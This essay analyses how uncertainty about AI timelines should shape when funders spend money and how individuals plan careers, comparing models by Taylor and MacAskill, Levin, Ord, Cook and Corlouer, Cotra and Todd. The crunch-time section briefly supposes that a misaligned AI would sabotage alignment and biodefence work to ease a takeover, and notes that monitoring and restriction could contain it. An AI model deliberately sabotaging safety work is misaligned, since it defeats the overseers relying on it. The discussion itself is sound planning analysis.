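The success curve measures how much people can reduce the risk of AI takeover. Taylor and MacAskill point out that the benefit also depends on how good the future would be without a takeover, which may vary with the date. They put a future in which AI takes over at 0 and the best achievable future at 1. The expected value of the future is then the chance of avoiding takeover multiplied by the value of a future without takeover, and there are two ways to raise it:

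takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

trajectory impact = increase in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

People who work on alignment mostly aim for takeover impact. Trajectory impact might come from stopping a small group from using AI to seize power, or from improving public debate. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% and the value of the future without takeover is 0.25, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.0025 to expected value, while raising that value by 0.01 adds 0.008.

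They compared worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. To estimate the value of each future, they assumed that almost all the value lies in futures close to the best one, and that reaching such a future requires four conditions. Power must not end up with fewer than 20 people. Civilisation must avoid other major catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and wars. Enough of the people in power must have values that would lead somewhere good after reflection. Those people must then reflect well and strike good bargains with people who want something else. Each estimate assumes that AI hasn't taken over and that the conditions above it in the table have been met.

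| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of a future without takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

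The last row is roughly the product of the four above it. (Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, so the fall after 2035 should be a little smaller.) Both think the future would be worth most if AI research were automated around 2035.

The main danger in 2027 is that somebody seizes power during a very fast takeoff. In that scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead, with a 22% chance that a coup or something similar follows. China has a 10% chance of gaining such a lead, followed by about a 50% chance that power ends up with very few people. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. By 2045, slower takeoff and better preparation reduce the American coup risk to 7%, but China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 50%.

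Readers who think the two countries are equally likely to end up with extreme concentration of power will disagree with that calculation. If Taylor's American coup risk applied to both, the value for 2045 would rise to about 0.20 and the value for 2035 to about 0.31. The middle date would still come out best, because Taylor also expects better values and reflection then. But those estimates also depend partly on China, and Taylor calls them "illegible guesses".

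If a future that follows automation in 2035 is worth more than one that follows automation in 2027, preventing a takeover in the 2035 scenario is also worth more. On Taylor's numbers, 0.27 ÷ 0.21 is 1.29, so work aimed at 2027 has to reduce takeover risk by 29% more than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. On MacAskill's numbers, it has to reduce the risk by 54% more. If a researcher could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, preparing for 2027 is better only if it would cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's numbers or 1.5 on MacAskill's. These figures treat the two dates as equally likely. If automation in 2027 were half as likely as automation in 2035, the required 1.3 or 1.5 points would double.

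The large gap between Taylor's and MacAskill's absolute numbers matters for choosing what to work on, though it doesn't affect these comparisons much. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, then on Taylor's figures, raising the value of the 2035 future by 0.01 is worth about three times as much as cutting takeover risk by one percentage point. On MacAskill's figures, it is worth about twelve times as much.

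Levin's multipliers cover how far people can reduce the risks, but not how good the resulting future would be. To account for that, the table multiplies Levin's weights by Forethought's estimates of the future's value. It uses the estimate for 2027 for the years before 2029, the estimate for 2035 for both middle periods and the estimate for 2045 for the years after 2036. The table applies only to work on preventing takeover.

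| Period | Levin's adjusted share | With Taylor's values | With MacAskill's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 44% | 40% | 35% |
| 2029–2032 | 24% | 29% | 30% |
| 2033–2036 | 19% | 23% | 24% |
| After 2036 | 13% | 8% | 10% |

The early period still gets the most weight, though with MacAskill's values it gets only slightly more than the next four years. The correction is modest because the values differ by at most a factor of two, while Levin's multipliers differ by a factor of nine. So how much people can reduce the risk at each date matters more here than how good the future would be.

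Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their own numbers. They first expected the future to be most valuable on long timelines, because the short ones seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds when they saw how much China's growing chance of leading affected the result. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short timeline first. They care more about the general point that planners should consider how valuable the future they are saving would be.

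### Different advice for workers and funders

Taylor and MacAskill think efforts to prevent takeover have the most leverage in scenarios two to ten years away. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should prepare for the early end of that range. In the 2027 scenario, the main shortage is of capable people, so this group could plausibly reduce the risk enough to pass the thresholds.

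Money is harder to use quickly because new organisations need time to hire and train staff. Tens of billions of dollars would be difficult to spend effectively by the end of 2027, so funders should prepare for scenarios closer to 2035. A slower takeoff might also give them a long period in which human-level AI systems can do safety research under human control. Funders could then pay for as many AI researchers as the available computers can run, without finding and training each one.

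This advice is almost a year old. Somebody preparing for the 2027 scenario had nearly two years in January and now has about one. The point is now stronger for funders, and even an experienced researcher now needs a project that can affect an AI company's decisions within months.

They tentatively recommend that people working to improve the future prepare for scenarios more than ten years away, because humanity is more likely to survive to enjoy the improvement if it has had longer to prepare. However, today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns so much about human values from human writing. They are unsure whether people could improve the future by more on a longer timeline. Researchers will understand the problems better by 2045, but many people who worry about AI currently work at the leading companies or know someone who does, and they would have much less access to a government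 project, especially one in China.

Greenblatt called this the counterargument he was most sympathetic to. It would justify moving effort towards later dates if a large share of the work should go to improving the future and such work has more leverage on long timelines. He was inclined to reject both claims but was very uncertain.

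## When should effort be spent, and when invested in growing it?

A donor who has decided which dates to prepare for still has to decide how fast to spend. Invested money grows, and a field can grow too if its members spend their time recruiting and training people instead of doing research. But that growth doesn't help if the chance to influence AI ends before the donor spends the money or the new people start work.

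Over a single year, the choice depends on two numbers. Suppose the donor's capacity, which could be money or staff, grows by a fraction g if nobody uses it, and the window has a chance h of closing during the year. A unit of capacity used now does one unit of good. The same unit kept for a year becomes 1 + g units, but it has only a 1 − h chance of being any use. Waiting pays if

(1 + g)(1 − h) > 1

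If capacity grows by 25% and the window has a 15% chance of closing, the left side is 1.25 × 0.85, or 1.06, and the donor should invest. If that chance is 25%, the left side is 0.94 and the donor should spend.

Spending now and investing are equally good when the yearly risk h equals g ÷ (1 + g). For money that earns 5% a year, that is 4.8%, so any higher yearly risk makes spending better. For a field that grows by 25% a year it is 20%, and for an investment that doubles every year it is 50%. With the invented hazard rates used earlier, the window had an 11.5% chance of closing each year, which would be a reason to spend money earning 5% but to keep building a field growing at 25%.

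The rule leads to absurd results if the donor applies it every year. With 25% annual growth and a 15% chance each year that the window closes, the donor should always wait under this rule. After ten years, the fund would be 9.3 times as large, but there would be an 80% chance that the window had closed, and the donor would still have spent nothing. This happens because the rule assumes that the thousandth researcher does as much good as the first.

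### Adding diminishing returns

Suppose instead that the good done each year grows with the square root of that year's spending, so that doubling spending does only 41% more good. The donor should then divide the money so that the last dollar spent each year does as much good as it would be expected to do if invested and spent the next year. To do this, the donor multiplies spending by [(1 + g)(1 − h)]² each year. Spending then rises by 13% a year in the first example and falls by 12% a year in the second. The donor spends something every year in both cases, and the rule now determines whether spending rises or falls.

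If g and h stay constant, the donor can follow this plan by spending the same fraction of the fund each year:

fraction to spend = 1 − (1 + g)(1 − h)²

| Yearly growth | 15% chance of closing | 25% chance of closing | 35% chance of closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 41% | 56% |
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 54% |
| 25% | 10% | 30% | 47% |

Probably no one can tell a 15% risk from a 25% risk. If so, no one can tell whether a fund growing at 25% should spend a tenth or three tenths of its money this year.

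### Which work should come first?

The formula treats all work the same, but some kinds lose more value than others when delayed. Ord discussed this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project.

One reason to do direct research late is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Ord calls this nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may learn afterwards that another problem mattered more, or that AI companies would have done the work anyway.

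Other kinds of work are better done early. Course setting means working out which direction a field should take, and a field that changes direction sooner wastes less effort. Self-improvement, such as learning a skill or fixing a badly run organisation, brings benefits in every later year. Growth brings in people or money that bring in more. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

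Ord's last consideration is serial depth. Some research consists of steps that people have to do in order, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. That is a reason to start direct research early, but it is the consideration Ord was least sure about. The examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord found it quite plausible that direct research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that growth or course setting had ten times as much. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on growth, course setting and self-improvement, and doing more direct research in the decades after. Some early research would still be needed to find out whether the risk was real and to interest academics in it. One reader thought this exception should be larger, because a group attracts researchers by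 doing interesting research, and if it only talks about doing research it will attract people who like to talk instead.

The advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which left about 25 years. Ord's current forecast for transformative AI leaves about 12 years, and the forecast by Lifland and colleagues may leave one or two. A recruiting drive that takes five years to produce useful researchers was an excellent investment on the 2014 forecast, but would be worth almost nothing on the shortest of today's forecasts.

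### An uncertain deadline favours some direct work now

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that Ord's picture leaves out an implication of uncertainty about the date. Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon, since later generations will be able to prepare only if it arrives late.

The argument again assumes that each doubling of effort does about the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt expects this when nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of one researcher's time or ten thousand years. The good done by one more year of work is then inversely proportional to the total work done before the deadline, so it is greater when the deadline is early.

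One reader of Ord's essay argued that early workers do a larger share of the total. Another replied that they only take the easy tasks and leave harder ones for everyone else, so the effects cancel out. Under Cotton-Barratt's formula, the second reader is right if the deadline is fixed, because only the total matters, not the order. If the deadline is uncertain, early work has an advantage because the deadline might come before the later workers arrive.

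Cotton-Barratt used median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The researchers thought an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one, that today's research would fit an early arrival 1.5 times as well, and that the late version of the problem would eventually receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so direct work for an early arrival was about three times as valuable even though an early arrival was much less likely.

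A second version assumes that work attracts more work. If people increase the total effort by 1% today, it stays 1% higher until the deadline, however late that is. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done for each case, and the median guess was three times as much for a late arrival. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work for a late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt concluded that people preparing for a late arrival should choose work largely for how well it attracts others.

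This fits Ord's advice fairly well, except that it reserves a substantial share of effort for direct work. The numbers are weak, since the first version's ratio is 0.12 with the lowest guesses and 153 with the highest. Forecasts have also changed a lot since 2015. If the two periods were now equally likely and the other guesses stayed the same, the two ratios would be 15 and 3, and both versions would favour direct work for an early arrival.

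### How fast should a whole field spend?

Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about when to give, built an early mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a fund decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Humanity survives if the research reaches an unknown amount before AGI arrives. With a median arrival date around 2050, spending under the best plan peaked at about 3% of the fund a year. With a median ten years away, the best plan was to spend 5% a year in the first decade.

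Those rates are low partly because money in the model is still useful after a good outcome, so the fund tries to have some left. In an earlier draft, where only survival counted, the fund spent much faster.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also assign value only to success. Two of the three stocks in their model are research and influence. Research is the ability to make AGI safe, given full control of it. Influence is control over how AGI gets built, whether through personal contacts or laws.

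| Stock | What increases it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Growth of 20% a year, slowing to 8.5% | Spending |
| Research | Spending, but twice the spending adds only 23% more | About 3% a year goes out of date |
| Influence | Spending, but twice the spending adds only 15% more | Half is gone after 2.8 years |

Influence also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, and may eventually cost 50 times what it did in 2015. Research and influence together determine how prepared the field is, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, like Yudkowsky's success curve. The funder then chooses the spending plan that gives the highest total of

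P(AGI arrives in year t) × P(success if it arrives in year t) × e^(−0.02t)

over all future years t. The last term reduces the weight of each later year by about 2%, because another catastrophe might make the work useless first.

Cook and Corlouer solved this for nine combinations of timelines and difficulty. The problem is "easy" if the chance of success would have been 25% had AGI arrived that year, "medium" if 10% and "hard" if 4%. The table gives the approximate share of capital to spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

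| Median arrival of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The recommended spending rate in every cell was higher than the field's actual rate at the time, which was at most 3%. Compared with spending a constant 4%, the best plan raised the discounted chance of success by 2% to 39% in relative terms, with the largest gains when AGI came soon.

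Funders should spend fastest on hard problems if AGI is near and slowest on them if it is far away. Work on a hard problem starts far down the flat part of the S-curve, where the next dollar achieves little. If funders have decades, they should save until they can afford to reach the steep part. If they have eight years, they can't wait for the money to grow.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted to thinking about some of them for only five minutes. It leaves out safety research that other people would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. It also assumes that no amount of influence can delay AGI. A month after publishing it, Cook ran the model with a range of values for nearly every input. The best constant rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These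 rates are still above 3%, but they support a sudden increase much less strongly than the 35% in the corner of the table.

### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer estimated that people in the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, including about $4 billion for AI risk. More than half of the total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed within weeks. A planner who saves should therefore consider the chance of losing the fund as well as the chance that the window closes. If the window has a 15% chance of closing over the next year and the fund has a separate 5% chance of being lost, the combined risk is about 19%, so a fund growing at 25% is barely worth keeping for another year.

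Forecasts have also changed. In October 2022 the Metaculus median for AGI was 2040, the middle row of the table. Someone who now expects AGI around 2030 has less time than the eight years between the top row's start date and its median.

The grant-maker Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It is spending more partly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and partly because new donors may soon arrive and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use much more money. Coefficient Giving concludes that money is worth more to these organisations today than in two years.

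On that argument, spending is also a way of investing. A grant that lets a laboratory train managers this year funds some research now and lets the laboratory absorb a larger grant in 2028. The one-year rule assumes that the donor must choose between using capacity and growing it, so it undervalues grants that do both.

### What is a warning worth?

Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a period before AGI in which funders know it is coming and how long they have. If they could spend 10% of their money during a six-month warning, the model's measure of success rose by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it rose by 56%. Oddly, the best plan also involved spending faster before the warning if funders expected to get one.

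The economist Philip Trammell found an error that affects these figures. The model raises spending to one power before the alarm and to a smaller power after it, so the comparison depends on whether the user measures money in millions or billions. Suppose research spending is $400 million a year and the powers are 0.3 and 0.05. In millions, 400^0.3 is 6.0 and 400^0.05 is 1.3, so the money has far less effect after the alarm. In billions, 0.4^0.3 is 0.76 and 0.4^0.05 is 0.96, so it has more. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm. The error therefore doesn't affect the table of spending rates, but it does affect the gains of 36% and 56%. A warning is probably valuable, but we can't tell how valuable from these percentages.

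Cook separately estimated the value of a better forecast by comparing a funder who believes in short timelines (a median of 2027) with one who believes in medium timelines (a median of 2039). If timelines are short, a funder who planned for medium ones scores 0.178, and one who planned correctly scores 0.213, which is 20% more. If timelines are medium, a funder who planned for short ones scores 0.127, and one who planned correctly scores 0.172, which is 35% more. The second mistake lowers the score more because the funder has spent money that would have kept growing.

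Smaller corrections to a forecast hardly matter. For example, a funder who raises their estimated chance of short timelines from 40% to 60% should barely change their spending plan, and gains almost nothing by changing it. More research on timelines is therefore most useful to funders who are nearly certain and might be wrong. Funders who already hold a broad forecast, as Ord recommends, can probably stop refining it and focus on giving.

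### Why would the peak come late?

Cook and Corlouer built a second model that covers capacity in general, not just money. In it, a group has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, staff and trust. The group can use them up to produce things that help immediately but soon go out of date, such as safety measures for current AI systems or favours from policymakers.

In every case tried, the group's maximum effort began after the year when AGI was most likely to arrive. This follows from the one-year rule. Suppose AGI is most likely to arrive in 2035, the chance of arrival falls by 5% each year after that, and the group's capacity grows by 20% a year. Waiting from 2035 to 2036 then multiplies the expected benefit by 1.20 × 0.95, or 1.14. The group should keep holding back until the chance of arrival falls faster than its capacity grows.

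The result is correct given those assumptions, but following it would be uncomfortable, because the group would still have most of its strength in reserve if AGI arrived in the most likely year. The timeline curve that Cook and Corlouer used also gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years. They note that if the curve put more weight on those years, more effort should be spent at the start.

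### One funder or many?

In both of Cook and Corlouer's models, one funder controls all the money. Trammell objected that most donors control only part of it, so they face a problem of game theory rather than optimisation. What each donor should do depends on what the others do, and the others may respond to that donor's choices.

Suppose the field should spend $1 billion this year. A donor who expects others to provide it can save everything, and the field still spends the right amount. But if every donor does this, nothing gets spent. Trammell studied such games and reached different conclusions about when to spend. Cook thought the simplification was good enough for AI risk, because the funders share a goal and the work they pay for probably doesn't change AI companies' behaviour much.

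The same issue came up in a 2026 dispute. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson suggest that a donor who expects transformative AI could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing it. They make the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it, and they don't think donors should treat AGI as a deadline.

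*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that in a draft by MacAskill, a large donor gives about 5% of their budget before the end of 2029, and argues that the share should be 30–50%. Carol N's main reason is that other donors who care about AI already own shares in AI companies. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding. If everyone's investments grow tenfold first, the same donor will have $10 billion, but the others may be giving $1 trillion a year.

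If a donor's influence depends on their share of the total, the rule for one donor becomes

(1 + g)(1 − h) ÷ (1 + G) > 1

where G is the growth in everyone's funding together. When g and G are equal, they cancel, and what remains is 1 − h, which can't exceed 1. However good the investment is, the donor should spend now. To defend saving, MacAskill would need to show that a 1% increase in total effort does much more good during the explosion than before it.

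MacAskill might have such an argument. Carol N points out that he cares a great deal about which good future humanity gets, not only about whether it survives, and that people may see more clearly how to affect this once the explosion has begun. Mowshowitz, whom one reader quotes, thinks that by then either it will be too late or things will be going well and money will be plentiful.

The investment returns are also in doubt. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, offers a simpler method that ignores them. It assumes that a donor's money will no longer matter after the singularity. A donor who knew the singularity was five years away would give 20% of their starting wealth each year, and one who knew it was ten years away would give 10%. A donor who thinks both equally likely can apply each plan to half the money, giving 15% a year for five years and then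 5% a year for the next five. For a donor whose median estimate is seven years, with a realistic spread, the method suggests giving around 20% in the first year and less each year after.

One reader thought Dickens should include returns of 50–100% a year, which some funds that bet on AI have recently earned. Dickens, who normally assumes 5%, replied that shares that do extremely well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. Donors who agree about AI risk might still disagree about whether to spend now because they expect different returns. By the one-year rule, a donor who expects 5% should spend if the window has more than a 4.8% chance of closing, while one who expects 100% should wait unless the chance is above 50%.

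### Saving for crunch time

The best argument for holding some money back is that it may soon buy AI labour. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a "crunch time" that begins when AI has largely taken over AI research and ends when AI becomes too powerful to control. By default it might last about 12 months. People could use that time to move AI labour from building better AI to alignment, biodefence, fixing software and perhaps helping governments negotiate.

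Cotra (now at METR, according to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*) was then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, where more than 80% of grant money went to people's salaries. She thought Open Philanthropy's best plan might be to have billions of dollars ready for crunch time and spend them very quickly on AI systems that could do those people's work.

The plan depends on crunch time lasting long enough to use. If AI went from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice before it was too late. It also depends on the order in which AI gains its abilities, because AI systems might become brilliant at making AI learn more efficiently while remaining poor at everything else. Cotra is fairly hopeful about technical safety research, because much of it resembles the work that AI already does well, but less hopeful about moral philosophy and policy.

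The AI might also be misaligned. It would then have reason to do bad work on both biodefence and alignment, since good work on either would make a takeover harder. People would have to check everything it did, which would be slow, or trust it, which could give it the power to take over. Cotra thinks people could still get useful work from early systems by monitoring and restricting them.

A donor may not be able to buy the best AI. A company with a large lead could keep its strongest systems for itself, or hold them back as too dangerous, as happened with Mythos Preview. Cotra expects AI labour to be for sale when crunch time begins, because the leading companies are close competitors, but she is very unsure what happens after that. The price could also rise steeply. A donor can partly insure against this by owning chips, or shares in companies such as Nvidia that would gain from it.

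Finally, the donor might hesitate to spend $10 billion on what could be a false alarm. Approval could also be slow, since a grant at Open Philanthropy could pass through as many as four layers of it. Coefficient Giving has since cut this to one approval besides the investigator's for a typical grant, and it approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. But a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour would not be a typical grant, so this faster process might not apply.

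Suppose each of these four conditions has a 70% chance of holding: crunch time lasts long enough, AI can do the work and people can trust it, the donor can buy that work, and the donor acts in time. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 24%. A dollar saved for crunch time would then have to do more than four times as much good when they hold as a dollar spent today to be worth saving. AI labour might well be that much cheaper than human labour, so holding a reserve could be reasonable. Diminishing returns are a reason not to save all the money.

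Some work can't wait for crunch time, however cheap AI becomes. Factories need time to produce stockpiles of protective equipment. An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down would need officials who had known about the idea for years, and they would still have to meet and approve it themselves. Cotra wants people to start this work now. She also wants AI companies to gradually increase the share of AI labour they give to safety, because she thinks the plan is most likely to fail if they leave the change until the end. Under pressure from competitors, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety.

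## What does an uncertain deadline mean for one person's career?

A funder can spread a budget across several possible dates, but most people can do only one job at a time. Benjamin Todd advises them to worry less about when AGI will arrive and ask which years of their career will do the most good. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he treats the time until those years as a person's planning horizon. For someone working on AI, the best years are probably those just before and after AGI. If takeoff is slow, there could still be plenty to do 10 or 15 years later. Todd therefore thinks everyone should plan at least five to ten years ahead.

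Todd plans across three scenarios. In the fast one, companies automate AI research by about 2030 at the latest, and AGI could arrive as early as 2028. In the middle one, a shortage of chips and other bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s, and very powerful AI arrives by the end of that decade. In the slow one, current methods stop improving or become too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades. He thinks the slow scenario is possible but wouldn't bet on it. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is close to the fast scenario.

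The later the deadline, the more a person gains from building career capital (skills, credentials, contacts and reputation) and from trying different kinds of work to see what suits them. If the deadline is close, they should mostly do whatever is most useful in the next couple of years.

### Is a year of training worth it?

Todd argues that training can be worthwhile even on a short horizon. He estimates that someone who spent a year becoming 20% more productive would make up for the lost year after "roughly four or five years", so the training would be worth doing on a five-year horizon.

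That is slightly too generous if the horizon includes the year of training. Each year after training adds an extra 0.2 of a year's work, so it takes five years of work to make up the lost one, or six years in total. Over five years, the person who trains does 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of work, compared with 5 if they had started immediately. Over ten years, they do 10.8, compared with 10.

In general, if training takes s years out of a horizon of N years,

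gain needed to break even = s ÷ (N − s)

| Time spent training | 5-year horizon | 7-year horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| 2 years | 67% | 40% | 25% |
| 5 years | Never breaks even | 250% | 100% |

Someone considering a one-year course doesn't need to know very precisely how long they have, but someone considering a PhD does. Todd adds that many people can gain much more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy, which often takes about a year.

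### A two-year master's degree

These sums give equal weight to every year within the horizon and none to later years. *Timelines to what* drops that assumption in an example about a public policy master's degree running from January 2027 to December 2028. In the example, the degree makes the graduate 40% more effective each year than someone who went straight into an entry-level policy job. This advantage lasts until the end of 2036, after which the rest of the graduate's CV matters more.

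Levin first tries the calculation with a single date. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the choice is between seven years of work and five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is an exact tie. Levin then weights the years by decision importance. The degree now pays if

gain > weight of the years lost ÷ weight of the years after

On Greenblatt's rough split, 15% of the importance falls before 2029 and 45% falls between 2029 and 2036. The degree is the better choice if the gain from it exceeds 15 ÷ 45, or 33%. With a gain of 40%, the degree is only slightly better, since the graduate scores 1.4 × 45 = 63 and the early starter scores 15 + 45 = 60.

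Adjusting for leverage reverses the answer. Levin triples the weight of work done before 2029, so the years lost to the degree count for 45, as much as all the years after it. The degree would therefore have to double the student's effectiveness to be worth it. Levin compares taking the job to reaching a fire immediately "with a less powerful hose".

A multiplier far below 3 is enough to change the answer. If the other assumptions hold, taking the job becomes the better choice once work before 2029 counts 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years, because 1.2 × 15 ÷ 45 is 40%. The table shows the effect of changing those assumptions one at a time.

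| Assumption | Gain needed, all years equal in leverage | Gain needed with Levin's multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 33% | 100% |
| The degree keeps helping after 2036 | 18% | 77% |
| The student does half as much good while studying as in the job | 17% | 50% |
| 30% of decision importance falls before 2029, not 15% | 81% | 243% |

A 40% gain is never enough with Levin's multipliers, but it is enough without them in every case except the last. The choice therefore depends mainly on how much one trusts those multipliers and how much weight one gives this year's forecasts.

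The example makes two more assumptions that are harder to put in a table. First, it assumes that only the degree makes the person more effective, but people also learn at work. The 40% must therefore be the gain over somebody with two years' experience, and a master's may not offer that much. Second, it assumes that the person can get the job without the degree. If employers reject everyone who lacks one, the person gives up very little by studying for two years.

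Levin thinks a master's is one of the more flexible ways to prepare for later dates. If nothing decisive happens before 2029, a graduate can use the degree in many situations, whereas research aimed at the AI of 2035 may concern the wrong technology. Even so, Levin is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's course and will probably not go back.

### Projects that take five years

Ord is more hopeful about slow work, largely because he has in mind gains much bigger than 40%. In the essay for Forethought, he recalls hesitating to start *The Precipice* because AGI might already be too close. He had time to finish the book, and people working on the largest risks now tell him it inspired them to start that work.

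After his book came out, he thought it was too late to write another. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight, since a new book with a one-in-five chance of arriving too late still has 80% of its expected value.

That calculation includes only the chance of being too late, and Ord acknowledges that how neglected AI risk is today can matter more. If the book took effect at the start of 2032 and the importance of decisions were spread evenly within each period, it would keep about 66% of its value on Greenblatt's split and about 38% on Levin's adjusted one. The book would have to do 1.25 times as much good as an equally lasting project with immediate results on Ord's figure, 1.5 times on Greenblatt's and 2.6 times on Levin's.

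Some slow projects easily do better than that. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks it has done thousands of times as much good as he would have done by donating alone. But both of Ord's examples are successes. Most new books and organisations have far less effect, and the people who start them can't know in advance how much theirs will have.

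In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord discusses the regret people expect to feel if AI makes years of their work useless. They might feel like a "chump", but that wouldn't mean they had chosen badly, because a good decision can still turn out badly.

He doesn't think each person has to hedge against every date. He compares AI to a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for ten. A nearby town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later, but the same people don't have to do both jobs. Somebody with a rare chance to build an institution can leave the urgent work to others, provided they haven't all made the same choice.

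### How far along is the career?

A student and a senior official may need different plans even if they agree on every forecast. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd guesses that a person who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He thinks younger people should usually prepare for the middle scenario because they will be in a much better position by then, even though they may be too late. Established people have less career capital left to gain, so they can concentrate on the fast scenario.

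The best year to aim for is the one when a person's ability multiplied by the leverage of work on AI is highest. Todd describes it more loosely as the point where rising ability crosses falling leverage. That year is still ahead as long as ability grows faster than leverage falls.

Ability that increases tenfold over ten years grows 26% a year, and a hundredfold increase is 58% a year. Levin's multipliers fall by a factor of nine between the years before 2029 and the years after 2036, or about 20% a year if the fall takes a decade. The table shows the value of a year's work if the person delays it by one year, with the same work done today worth 1. The last column also includes the 11.5% yearly chance that the window closes, which comes from the invented hazard rates.

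| Person | Growth in ability | Value a year later | Allowing for the window closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior official | 5% a year | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Graduate heading for a tenfold increase | 26% a year | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Graduate heading for a hundredfold increase | 58% a year | 1.27 | 1.13 |

The official's best year to act is this one. A graduate who could become 100 times as influential should keep building career capital, but one who could become 10 times as influential would achieve about as much by acting now as by waiting. Most graduates who enter government never reach a post where they could decide much about AI. A one-in-ten chance of a hundredfold increase in influence is worth about the same on average as a certain tenfold increase, so many people who advise the young, as Todd does, could defend recommending either choice.

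The official already has what the student is trying to acquire, so they could learn how inspectors might check a data centre, or draft a law that ministers could use after an accident, without another qualification. An official near the end of a posting might also do more good by staying another year than by accepting a promotion to a department that doesn't work on AI.

A researcher at a leading AI company may have the most influence today and the least time left to use it, because the company is trying to automate that researcher's job. Todd warns against leaving such work too early. As long as AI can do only part of a job, the part left for people becomes the bottleneck and therefore more valuable. Engineers already feel busier because they have to review so much AI-written code. The researcher's influence could keep rising until AI can do almost everything, and then fall within months.

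The researcher also has to ask whether the work brings the deadline closer. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, decided to leave. Booth (2026) reports in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* that Coxon believes the AI race is putting humanity at risk. Someone who resigns loses the chance to influence decisions from inside but can speak more freely in public. The loss is larger for a safety tester whom the company couldn't easily replace than for an engineer who makes training faster. According to The Cognitive Revolution's summary, Todd advises people at these companies to keep questioning their motives and to pay attention to how colleagues affect them.

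### PhDs and quicker routes

The student still has to decide about the PhD. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports a June 2026 talk to young researchers by the Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He argued that if AGI arrives within three years, the usual path from PhD to postdoc to a permanent academic job is no longer a safe plan. He said a single prompt to a new model might soon outdo a result that took a researcher two years. He recommended research that benefits as computing power grows, such as applying AI to science, and also suggested AI safety and governance.

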